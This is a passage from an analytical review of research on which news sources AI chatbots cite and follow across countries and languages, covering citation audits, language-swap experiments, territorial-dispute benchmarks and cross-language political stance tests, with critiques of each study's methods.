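| | Local | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 |
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 |

The abstract's claim that language models return a less diverse set of sources than search engines is plainly true for foreigners. For locals, though, Google's results came from a narrower set of outlets than Grok's and probably Claude's (Claude was available in only five of the nine countries). A Mexican who switched from Google to Grok in 2025 might well have seen more outlets but fewer Mexican ones. Narrow selection also predates chatbots. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews earlier studies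 in which traditional search engines kept returning the same few popular outlets, whoever was searching.

Kerche and colleagues say that results should include both local and international sources, but the 41.3% isn't a target. The figure also depends on what people look for. They cite an earlier count of Google News home pages, where domestic sources made up 88.9% of the page in Brazil, 78.3% in Mexico and 63% in Colombia. Some of the difference between those figures and 41.3% probably comes from the choice of events, because a home page is a selection of a country's news, while GDELT's events include many that interest foreigners.

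### When a different source gives a different answer

A low domestic share matters partly because foreign and domestic outlets don't always report the same facts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions over fourteen days in February 2026. The questions came from same-day reporting by six BBC services: US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question asked for a detail from one article and had five possible answers. One Hindi question asked when and where on a road in Kanpur a Lamborghini had crashed.

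The chatbots averaged 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% for the other five services. Every model did worst in Hindi, with scores from 90% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55% for GPT-4o mini. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish all came within 2.4 points of English, so the Hindi gap isn't a general penalty for languages other than English.

Suzgun and colleagues also counted the links. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited the English Wikipedia more than any other site, at 3.1% of citations. Hindustan Times had 2.5%, Aaj Tak 2.2% and India Today 2.1%. Of those three outlets, only Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi.

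All three outlets are Indian, and together they have more than twice Wikipedia's share of citations. Wikipedia can still top the list because citations of the press are spread over many newspapers. The count shows that chatbots relied on English-language sources when people asked in Hindi, but not that they relied on foreign coverage, because Suzgun and colleagues labelled sites by language and not by country.

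In their clearest example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers. When asked about the story in Hindi, the models instead gave figures of 10–12% from English maritime sources. Those figures cover a different time and scope, so both could be right. The example does not rule out that the English source was Indian.

BBC Hindi is a foreign outlet, so the Hindi score measures how well chatbots recover what a British broadcaster reported in Hindi. A chatbot could get the same facts from any source, but it would lose the point if it used a different figure from an Indian newspaper. A fairer test of domestic sourcing would take its questions from Dainik Jagran or Aaj Tak. Chatbots might do worse on those questions, since the BBC is unusually easy to find on the web.

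Citation counts are also harder to interpret because the BBC blocks many AI companies from collecting its pages and has threatened legal action. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini hardly ever did. Claude still got 90% of the questions right and GPT-5 85%, presumably by drawing on other outlets that carried the same facts.

Suzgun and colleagues sent every question from servers in the United States, so their Hindi speaker belongs to the diaspora in the terms of the Latin American audit. They acknowledge that someone asking from India might see fewer English sources. BBC Hindi also ran more local, transport and education stories, which are hard for chatbots everywhere. Comparing stories on similar topics narrowed the Hindi gap but didn't close it.

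Three LLM judges sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39%, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it had substituted a source on the right topic with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right source. The judges agreed unanimously on just over half of the cases, so the exact split is uncertain, but most errors seem to come from the search. Source substitution caused a similar share of errors for Hindi (38.5%) and for the French service (39.5%), although the French service was much more accurate overall.

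### Links and names in Canada

Canada has a French-language press and a large English-language one, with a much larger American press next door. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) of McGill University tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok use Canadian journalism, first without web search and then with it.

Models without search were asked about 2,267 Canadian news stories, 1,511 in English and 756 in French, from January 2024 to February 2026. For stories from before a model's training text ended, 74% of the answers showed at least partial knowledge. Of those, 92% gave no source. An audit that counts citations would find few in these answers, even though the models probably learned much of this information from Canadian reporting.

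Among answers about stories that the training text could have covered, nearly the same share cited nothing for English stories (82%) as for French stories (81%). Bridgman and Owen report that French-language outlets appeared in 10% of responses to French stories, and they call French-language journalism "doubly disadvantaged". But if about a fifth of those responses cited anything, 10% could mean that French outlets appeared in around half of the ones that did. Showing a disadvantage would require comparing this figure with the matching one for English outlets.

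Four chatbots with search switched on answered questions about 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets published in February 2026. The basic question described the topic without naming the outlet or requesting sources. Across the four chatbots, 52% of answers linked to at least one Canadian news site, and 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

The ranking of the chatbots depends on whether one counts links or named sources. Gemini linked to a Canadian news site in 69% of its answers but named a Canadian source in only 2%. ChatGPT linked to one in 29%, the lowest share of the four, but named one in 54%. Someone who reads an answer without clicking its links would learn more about its Canadian sources from ChatGPT than from Gemini. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, all four chatbots named the outlet in most answers, from 74% for Grok to 97% for Claude.

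The 52% is the share of answers with at least one Canadian link, so an answer with one Canadian link and nine American ones counts as a success, although its domestic share is 10%. ChatGPT included some link in over 90% of its responses, and Bridgman and Owen say many of the links led to Wikipedia, Reuters, the Associated Press or American outlets. Their measure also depends on a fixed list of 76 Canadian news domains. It would miss a Canadian outlet that isn't on the list but would count Yahoo News Canada, the local portal of an American company.

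The only evidence for French with search is a spot check in which Bridgman and Owen put questions about five of the articles to the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude websites. Neither found the article from Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster. They found the one from La Presse Canadienne, a news agency, only through English-language copies. Two articles are very little evidence, but they are a reason to test whether a French-speaking Quebecer could get an answer with a high domestic share that rests entirely on the English-Canadian press.

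### Retrieved, cited and used

Suppose a chatbot searches for news about a Brazilian court case and retrieves ten articles, six of them Brazilian. It cites three, one of them Brazilian. The domestic share is 60% if the tester counts retrieved articles and 33% if the tester counts cited ones. The answer's main argument might also come from something the model learned in training rather than from any of the articles.

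The number of pages an AI system visits can differ a lot from the number it cites. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) examined about 14,000 real interactions with AI search systems. Perplexity visited around a dozen relevant websites per question and cited only a few. When answering the same question, models added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each extra page they visited, depending on the model.

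Gemini gave no citations in 92% of the responses in that dataset. In Suzgun and colleagues' test a few months later, Gemini 3 Flash cited at least one page in 98% of its answers. The Gemini versions differed, and Suzgun and colleagues had told the chatbots to cite their sources. An audit that asks for sources can measure behaviour that ordinary users rarely see.

Auditors also can't always tell which page a link leads to. Gemini returns redirect addresses, so Suzgun and colleagues couldn't analyse its sources as closely as the other models' sources. Bridgman and Owen dealt with this by reading the site's name from the title attached to each citation.

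Researchers can establish which sources a model retrieved or cited more easily than which ones it used. They distinguish a correct citation, where the page supports the sentence, from a faithful one. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as faithful if the answer causally depends on the cited page. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) A model can also answer from memory and then attach a passage that fits, as *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explain.

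Counting an answer's citations can give the wrong impression of where its framing came from. When asked about India's citizenship law, a model might describe it as an anti-Muslim measure because that was the usual description in the foreign coverage it learned from, then cite a Hindustan Times report that confirms the law's date and main provisions. The citation is correct and all the cited sources are domestic, but the framing came from foreign coverage. A model can also repeat arguments from the Indian press and link to Reuters.

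### Wire stories, missing outlets and partisan sites

News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell their reports to newspapers around the world. If a chatbot cites a Colombian newspaper that has reprinted an Associated Press story, an audit that classifies sources by web address counts the American reporting as Colombian. One event in the Latin American audit is a United Nations warning about indigenous groups in Colombia, and GDELT's record for it lists the Associated Press among the organisations involved. Citing any Colombian site that carried the agency's version would have raised the domestic share.

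Classifying sources by web address can also count domestic reporting as foreign, when a foreign portal reprints a domestic agency's story. Even within a country, the wrong outlet can get credit. In Bridgman and Owen's spot check, Claude gave facts from a Toronto Star report about a cancelled block of flats but attributed them to Toronto Life, a free source that had repeated them. A careful auditor would read bylines and agency credits, or search for matching text in other outlets, which takes much longer than checking an address.

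Contracts and blocking keep other outlets out of AI answers. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. The BBC, the country's most popular and trusted news outlet, never appeared in the answers of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, the Telegraph in 4%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none.

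IPPR points out that the Guardian has a licensing agreement with ChatGPT's owner, while the BBC has tried to block AI companies. Perplexity still used the BBC in 36% of its answers, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used it in 52.5%. Gemini, also a Google product, never used it. So a British user's sources depend partly on which companies have signed agreements and which products a publisher's blocks cover.

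Domestic share, the proportion of citations that go to a country's own outlets, barely measures how well those outlets represent its political debate. In IPPR's test, ChatGPT's top four news sources were the Guardian, Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times, which would give it a respectable domestic share for Britain. But the BBC was missing, and the big right-leaning papers, which carry much of one side of Britain's political argument, were nearly absent. A model could cite only British outlets and still leave that side out. An audit could report, next to the domestic share, how much of the country's news audience the cited outlets reach.

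Some partisan sites pose as local newspapers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with prompts about the 2026 American midterm elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of twelve such sites. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

Two of the sites covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media runs one of them, The Alaska Independent. One Nation, a group aligned with the Republican Party, runs the other, The Alaska Navigator. Any audit that classifies outlets by country would count both as domestic, and their names suggest that they are based in Alaska.

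The 48.2% figure doesn't measure the rate for election questions in general, because NewsGuard's prompts involved the twelve sites. The percentages for each chatbot are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, in which case ChatGPT's 70.8% and Copilot's 54.2% differ by only four answers. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks had published far more often at the time. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sources in chatbot answers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain why the answers almost never included warnings.

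Auditors could handle such sites by recording each outlet's owner as well as its country, and noting whether the outlet discloses who owns it. Local knowledge helps with this. A local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, identified the organisations behind the two Alaskan sites.

### What EU data access could add

Most of these problems persist because outsiders see only what a company's interface shows them. European law may soon let some outsiders see more. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this classification.

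The duties that follow from ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service poses to society, which by law include harm to media pluralism. They argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

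Under Article 40(4), researchers who pass a vetting process can request internal data to study these risks. Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can collect publicly accessible data from ChatGPT's interface. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI Overviews reduce visits to news sites.

The most useful internal data for a citation audit would be a record of each search that lists the query the model wrote and the pages it received, opened and cited. Kerche and colleagues could then have scored GPT-4o mini on the same basis as the other models. Researchers could also see whether foreign outlets already dominate the search results or come to dominate when the model chooses among them. A list of the publishers OpenAI excludes would let researchers separate the effects of blocking from those of ranking. Samples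 of real questions, with users' details removed, would show whether people who write in Polish or Catalan get different outlets from people who write in English.

OpenAI may contest how much of this researchers can have, since nobody has tested the rules on a chatbot. The law also concerns risks within the EU, so a request about coverage of Spain should be easier to justify than one about Brazil. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but it often answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system that OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled.

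Even a complete search record would show which documents the model received, but not which of them changed the answer. To find that out, researchers have to alter the documents and ask the question again, as they do in laboratory tests of language preference.

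## Testing which documents a model follows when sources conflict

Suppose a Hindi article says that 20,000 people joined a protest and an English article says 5,000. A researcher gives a model both articles and asks how many people came. Then the researcher swaps the languages, so that the Hindi article says 5,000 and the English one 20,000, and asks again. If the model answers 20,000 both times, something other than language decided the answer. If it answers 5,000 and then 20,000, it took the figure from the English article each time, and language is the likely reason.

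This design always gives the model both articles, so a failed search can't affect the result. When a live chatbot leaves out a Hindi article, the search may have missed it, and failed searches seem to cause most of the errors chatbots make about the news. However, the result doesn't show how often a real search would return both articles.

### Search and answer, measured separately

*Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2025) tested the search step and the answering step separately. It used 170 documents in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic about two invented events, a festival and a war, so that a model can't answer from memory and no real controversy triggers its safety rules. Two sets of documents disagree about each event. For example, one set describes a planet full of minions and the other a planet full of wonders. In the war, each set sides with one of two feuding families.

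In a preprint of the same paper, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) say they wrote ten core facts for each event by hand and edited them to make the rival version. They used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the facts and turn them into stories and news items, and Google Translate to produce the versions in other languages. To check that the events were unknown, they asked each model about the invented names and searched Google for them.

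For the search step, they tested eight embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can find the documents most similar to a question. On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the question. If the documents were spread evenly over the five languages, a search that ignored language would give about 20%. After the question's own language, the most favoured language depended on the embedding model. For questions in German, Chinese and Hindi, an older OpenAI model favoured Arabic documents, while OpenAI's newer models favoured English ones.

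For the answering step, Sharma and colleagues gave models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus both sets of documents, in every combination of the five languages. Answers followed the documents in the question's language 42% of the time and those in another language 30% of the time. They drew on both in 9% of cases and on neither in 20%. The gap depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Followed documents in the question's language | Followed documents in another language |
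|---|---|---|
| Broad request for information about the festival | 57% | 25% |
| Fact on which the documents contradict each other | 35% | 12% |
| Fact that only one set contains | 41% | 40% |
| Choice between two facts named in the question | 29% | 28% |
| Neutral question about the war | 45% | 34% |
| Leading question about the war | 43% | 36% |

People who ask a broad question, such as "What are Indians arguing about?", mostly get what the documents in their own language contain. If they already know about a particular claim and ask for it, they have about the same chance of getting it from documents in either language.

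The war questions are the closest to politics, and the gap on them is only 7 to 11 percentage points. The scoring is also less reliable for these questions. Sharma and colleagues translated each answer into English, and software measured how similar it was to two reference answers, one from each side's documents. An answer counted as using both sides if it closely resembled both references. A short answer that gave each side's case in a sentence could fail that test, so the 9% may be too low.

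### Swapping languages inside real news articles

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) runs the swap test with newer models and real news. Östling and Kurfalı took up to 34 articles, about 25,000 words in total, from Wikinews, ProPublica and Democracy Now!, and inserted invented sentences that contradict each other into two of them. For example, one names John Delcroft as the original singer of a band called Cinderfax, and the other names John Ashwren. The researchers translated the articles into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish with Google Translate, then asked twelve models who the singer was.

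They counted language as decisive only if the model gave the name from the same language before and after the swap. They asked about each of 240 pairs of article collections in five languages, which makes 1,200 trials per model.

The models almost never revealed that the articles disagreed, but the prompt had asked for only the full name, which left almost no room for mentioning a conflict. With collections of about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 never gave both names in its 2,400 answers. When that instruction was removed, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 37% of answers and the smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 12%. With 25,000 words of articles, GPT-5 nano's figure fell to 0.4%.

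The table covers six of the models on the longest collections. The first column, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of the 1,200 trials decided by language. The other columns show how often each language won among the trials that included it and were decided by language, averaged over the five prompt languages.

| | Decided by language | English won | German won | Chinese won | Turkish won | Russian won |
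|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 90% | 62% | 34% | 33% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 53% | 86% | 67% | 44% | 49% | 14% |
| GPT-5 nano | 40% | 29% | 36% | 80% | 88% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33% | 54% | 43% | 80% | 61% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 39% | 61% | 77% | 71% | 20% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 46% | 76% | 67% | 68% | 4% |

The first column contradicts the paper's text, in which Östling and Kurfalı conclude that factors other than language decide at least 90% of cases. They seem to have divided by the wrong number. Language decided 97 of GPT-5 mini's English–Russian trials, which they compare with a maximum of 1,200, but those 1,200 trials cover ten language pairs, so each pair had only 120. Language therefore decided 81% of that model's English–Russian trials, much more than the paper suggests.

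GPT-5.2 strongly preferred English articles. In the 480 trials where one of the two articles was in English, it gave the English article's name both times in 273 and the other article's name both times in only 29. This preference varied little with the prompt language, from 87% of decided trials with Turkish prompts to 97% with English ones. Prompt language mattered more for Russian articles, which the model chose in 67% of their decided trials with Russian prompts and at most 20% with prompts in any other language.

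But GPT-5 nano, from the same company, mostly followed Turkish and Chinese documents, so a preference for English isn't common to all language models. The one bias nearly all the models shared was against Russian. Across the twelve models, Östling and Kurfalı estimate that when a model chose between English and Russian documents based on language, the odds favoured English by between 7 and 38 to one. The models could retrieve names from all-Russian collections, so an inability to read Russian doesn't explain this bias. The amount of training text in each language doesn't fully explain the models' preferences either, since they often chose Turkish over English. Models made in China had similar biases to Western ones, apart from a slight tendency against English.

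All the articles were originally in English, and the invented people have English-sounding names. A model might favor an English article for that reason alone. Östling and Kurfalı also ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting. They cite other research in which leading models found about 60% of inserted contradictions when prompted to look for them.

The swap test shows which source a model follows when sources disagree on a singer's name and only one can be right. Supporters' and critics' accounts of India's citizenship law, however, can both be accurate, and a good answer would include both. The test doesn't show how much of each side's case a model would include in a longer answer.

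### Preference or weaker reading?

A model may cite few Swahili documents because it favours English ones or because it reads Swahili badly. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both explanations in *Linguistic Nepotism*, although they emphasise preference. They tested six open-weight models on documents in English and eight other languages.

Ki and colleagues began with 270 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each with several relevant English documents. OpenAI's o3 model wrote answers with numbered citations, and the researchers used automatic checks to keep 792 sentences whose citations were correct. They then gave each model the documents and one of these sentences, followed by an opening square bracket, and recorded which document number the model gave the highest probability as the next word. This measures which source a model chooses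 without having it write a whole answer.

Next, they translated only the correct document and left the others in English. If $A_{\ell}$ is the share of correct citations when that document is in language $\ell$, the measure of preference is

$$\Delta_{\ell} = A_{\ell} - A_{\text{English}}$$

A negative value means the model cited the document correctly less often after translation. All 48 combinations of model and language had negative values. The table gives accuracy for five of the models.

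| | English | French | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 62.9% | 59.5% | 53.0% |
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0% | 48.5% | 43.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.0% | 76.0% | 72.6% | 54.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2% | 79.0% | 78.4% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 77.4% | 67.3% | 67.3% |

The accuracy loss was usually greatest when the correct document was in the middle of the list. Ki and colleagues also looked at the model's intermediate layers, the successive stages of its calculation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of document emerged at around layers 20 to 22 of 32 and rarely changed after that. The model didn't start with an English document and correct itself later.

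A further test in the appendix helps to separate preference from reading ability. Ki and colleagues translated all the documents, so that no English ones were left to compete. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on Arabic rose from 67.3% to 77.4%, still 8.5 points below its accuracy on English. Although Ki and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that the preference for English persists, it more likely means that the model matched English sentences to Arabic documents less well, because there were no English documents to favour. If so, competition from English documents explains a little over half of the 18.6-point loss for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 2.3 of the 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

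When the questions were in other languages, 28 of the 48 combinations were most accurate with the correct document in the question's language and the other documents in English. This agrees with *Faux Polyglot*. However, o3 had written the sentences from documents in the question's language, so shared wording could produce some of the effect.

Ki and colleagues tested whether models also rely more on the English documents they cite. They used a tool that removes sentences from the documents and estimates how much each removal changes the probability of the model's statement. The correct document had the most influence when it was in English. So a document's language seems to affect how much the model uses it, as well as whether the model cites it.

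Ki and colleagues also tested whether models prefer an English document even when it is irrelevant, using 231 questions that each came with one relevant and one irrelevant document. When the relevant document was translated and the irrelevant one was in English, accuracy fell in 41 of 48 combinations of model and language, mostly by a small amount. Llama 3.3 70B cited the relevant document 97.4% of the time when both were in English, and between 92.6% and 96.1% when the relevant one was in another language. The largest fall was for Aya with Swahili, from 73.6% to 56.7%, but Aya doesn't officially support Swahili. Four of the six models still chose the relevant document at least 86% of the time in every language, although Ki and colleagues write that models "frequently" cite irrelevant English documents.

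None of these three studies identifies the country a document comes from, so their results can't show a preference for foreign coverage. All three also use translated text, which removes many of the differences between a country's own press and foreign coverage in another language.

### Territorial disputes and the concurrence score

Territorial disputes connect languages to countries more directly, because each claimant has its own version of who owns the land. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) built the BordIRlines dataset from 720 existing questions about 251 disputed territories and 7,436 Wikipedia passages in 49 languages. The multiple-choice questions ask whether a place is a territory of country X or country Y, as quoted in *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning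 Argumentations* (2025).

To score the answers, Li and colleagues use a concurrence score, which is 100 if two answers name the same country and 0 if they don't. They calculate three measures from it:

- **Factuality** compares the answer given in English with the country recorded in a reference database.
- **Consistency** compares the answers in every pair of languages and takes the average.
- **Geopolitical bias** compares agreement with the database in the controlling country's language, $C$, with agreement in the other claimants' languages, $N$:

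$$\Delta = \frac{C-N}{N}$$

Ceuta is a Spanish city on the North African coast that Morocco claims. If a model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic, only one of the three pairs of answers agrees, so the consistency is 33. If a model's answers match the database 80% of the time in the controlling countries' languages and 40% of the time in the other claimants' languages, the bias measure $\Delta$ is 100%.

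The passages changed the answers considerably. The consistency of Command R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, rose from 64.2 without passages to 74.3 with Wikipedia passages in the question's language and 78.7 with passages in all the relevant languages. Its bias fell from 28.7 to 12.2 and then 5.9. But for GPT-4o mini, passages only in the question's language lowered consistency from 78.6 to 71.7. These effects appeared even though GPT-4o labeled only about a fifth of the passages as directly discussing a territory's status.

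Consistency across languages is a sensible aim for a question about who controls Ceuta. It is a worse aim for political arguments, because a model that repeated one government's position in every language would get a perfect score.

### State media for home and foreign audiences

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* describes a version of this experiment that replaces Wikipedia with articles from state media. The outlets range from editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, to government-controlled ones, such as Russia's RT. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command R and Llama 3.1 8B answered the BordIRlines questions.

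The researchers varied the articles' intended audience and the mix of countries they came from. They treated articles in a country's own languages as coverage for domestic readers and articles in English as coverage for foreign readers. For English-speaking countries, English articles also counted as domestic coverage. In one condition, the model received only articles from the country whose language matched the question's. For instance, a question in Russian about Crimea came with articles from Russian outlets. In the other condition, the articles came from a pool of outlets from all the countries claiming the territory.

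English articles from a single country produced the most divided answers. For Llama and Command R, $\Delta$ was over 100%, so agreement with the database was more than twice as high in the controlling country's language as in the other claimants' languages. Home-language articles divided the answers less. For every model and both kinds of article, pooling articles from the claimants' outlets increased consistency and reduced $\Delta$.

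State media aimed abroad may well push a country's claims harder, but the models may also follow English text more readily, and the experiment can't show how much each contributes to this effect. Researchers could use a language swap here too, translating the English articles into the home language and the home-language articles into English, to see whether the effect depends on the articles' content or their language.

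Agreement with the database fell in 8 of the 16 state-media settings, stayed about the same in 6 and rose in 2. The largest drops came with pooled articles, especially those in the home languages. Mixing the claimants' outlets made answers more alike across languages but moved the English answer further from the database's reference answer. Agreement rose in 7 of the 8 Wikipedia settings, which isn't surprising, since the reference answers also come from Wikipedia.

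A pool of articles from all the claimants' outlets can be unbalanced. In the dataset's comparison of Russia and Ukraine, government-controlled Russian outlets contribute 215,984 English articles and Ukrainian ones contribute 4,066. A search for the articles closest to a question about Crimea could therefore return mostly articles from Russian outlets.

State media also make up only part of a country's press. Private outlets dominate in the United States, and the dataset includes little from India because Indian state media are mostly radio and television. This may matter less for a border dispute, since governments and oppositions often make the same claim. But state media coverage of India's citizenship law would provide the government's case and little of the protesters'.

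### Swapping the outlet instead of the language

To test origin directly, researchers would need to keep the language the same and vary the outlet. They could give a model a Hindustan Times report and a Guardian report on the citizenship law, both in English, and ask a neutral question, then repeat the question with both reports in Hindi. If the answer drew mostly on the Guardian's report each time, language could not be the reason.

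Swapping the newspapers' names while leaving the texts unchanged would show whether the model was responding to the outlet's reputation or to what the article said. The researchers could count how many of each report's arguments appear in the answer, instead of recording only which report the model followed. The test would still need many pairs of reports, because one report in a pair might be longer or better written.

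Researchers should also vary the number of copies of each report. Östling and Kurfalı cite research by Schuster and colleagues in which repetition could lead models to follow unknown or unreliable sources over highly credible ones. Ten reprints of a Reuters story might therefore outweigh one original report from a paper in Assam. Researchers could give the model one domestic report and ten copies of a foreign one, then reverse the numbers.

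## Asking the same question in different languages

Someone could ask a chatbot in Hindi whether India's citizenship law is fair, ask again in English, and compare the stances of the two answers. Researchers often run tests like this because they only need questions, translations and a way to score the replies.

If the Hindi answer is more favourable to the law, it may reflect the Hindi press. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, describes putting seven questions about Russian propaganda narratives to leading models, and writes that AI systems deliver "different versions of reality" in different languages. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, propose that answers differ because a ChatGPT query roughly amounts to a large content analysis of what people have published online in the language of the query.

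This conclusion depends on several unstated assumptions. The translated question may have a different tone from the original. The model may understand Hindi less well than English, or assume that a Hindi speaker is Indian and answer accordingly. Even if Hindi training text causes the difference, that text includes forum posts and government pages as well as journalism. And some Hindi journalism, such as BBC Hindi's, is foreign coverage.

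### Placing a neutral answer between two sides

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on ordinary policy topics. It prompted 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, democracy and public transport. On each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral.

The researchers ran each passage through an embedding model. From the resulting numbers, a simple classifier then learned which pattern separates the ten passages in favour from the ten against. Finally, it scored the neutral passages. If $x$ is a passage's list of numbers and $\hat{\beta}$ is the set of weights the classifier learned, the score is

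$$s(x) = 2\sigma(x^{\top}\hat{\beta}) - 1$$

The function $\sigma$ gives the estimated probability that the passage belongs to the case in favor. A passage with a probability of 70% scores 0.4, and one equally likely to belong to either side scores 0. The average over the ten passages is the neutral point. Amayuelas and colleagues calculated it with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale and averaged them.

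This method doesn't need an outside scale such as the Political Compass, because the model writes both sides itself. But those sides can differ between languages. If a model writes the same neutral passage about immigration in Thai and English but makes a milder case against immigration in Thai, the neutral passage will look more like the case against in Thai than in English. The neutral point will therefore shift between the languages even though the passage is the same.

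Human readers agreed only loosely with the classifier's scores. For single passages, the rank correlation between a reader and the classifier was 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two readers of English. For averages by topic, the correlations with the classifier were 0.51 to 0.77.

Amayuelas and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in the scores came from each factor. The second column of figures leaves out variation among the ten passages written for the same model, language and topic.

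| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of systematic variation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences among the ten passages | 88.0% | – |
| Language, depending on the topic | 6.4% | 54% |
| Language, regardless of topic | 1.0% | 8% |
| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Everything involving the model | 1.4% | 12% |

The two language rows add up to 62% of the systematic variation, about five times the model's share, but only 7.4% of all variation, because 88% of all variation isn't systematic. Most of that 88% seems to come from the wording of the prompts, although some could be scoring error. The ten passages came from ten differently worded prompts, and removing the randomness from five of the models' writing left the 88% almost unchanged for those models. Anyone who compares one Hindi answer with one English answer is therefore likely to see mostly the effect of wording.

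Languages in the table also rarely lean one way on every topic. On democracy, the neutral point was closest to the supporting case in Arabic and closest to the opposing case in Japanese. On public transport, it was much closer to the supporting case in Chinese than in Portuguese for all 11 models. Differences between the Chinese-language and Portuguese-language press seem unlikely to explain that gap. The prompts asked models to support or oppose "urban mobility", which is an unusual thing to oppose, and models may interpret the translated phrase differently in each language.

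Spanish and Russian had the most similar patterns across topics, followed by German and Portuguese, then Hindi and Swahili. Amayuelas and colleagues also compared the neutral points with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. None of the 11 topics they could match showed a significant correlation. With only 16 languages, the test could easily miss a real relationship, but the results give little support to the idea that a model's answers in each language reflect the politics of that language's speakers.

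### Why five Western languages gave similar answers

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) asked models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. They found no significant overall differences between the answers in English and those in the other four languages. The main exception was environmental protection, which models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

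The researchers then trained two models on left-wing or right-wing positions taken from English-language party manifestos. The models' answers shifted in the same direction in all five languages. Training in English can therefore change a model's political answers in German, even without new German training text.

The results of the larger test don't support one possible explanation for the contrast with Amayuelas and colleagues, that Western languages resemble one another. In the neutral points that Amayuelas and colleagues published, English, French, German and Spanish differ from one another almost as much as all 16 languages do. The standard deviation, pooled over the 14 topics, works out at about 0.26 for those four languages and 0.27 for the full set.

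Averaging across issues is a better explanation. If German answers are further left than English ones on the environment and further right on crime, the overall difference may be close to zero. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the effect of language depends mostly on the topic, so an overall left–right score would hide much of the effect. Weeber and colleagues looked at separate issues, but with fewer statements for each, which makes differences harder to detect.

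The choice of models probably matters too. Weeber and colleagues kept only the six of 15 models that passed at least half of the tests for consistent answers, and most of those six were small. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) reviews earlier research in which smaller models varied less between languages.

The agree-or-disagree format can't be the whole explanation. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the Political Compass, which also uses fixed answers, in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models. The models in some of those pairs had nearly equal scores, so a small shift was enough to reverse their order.

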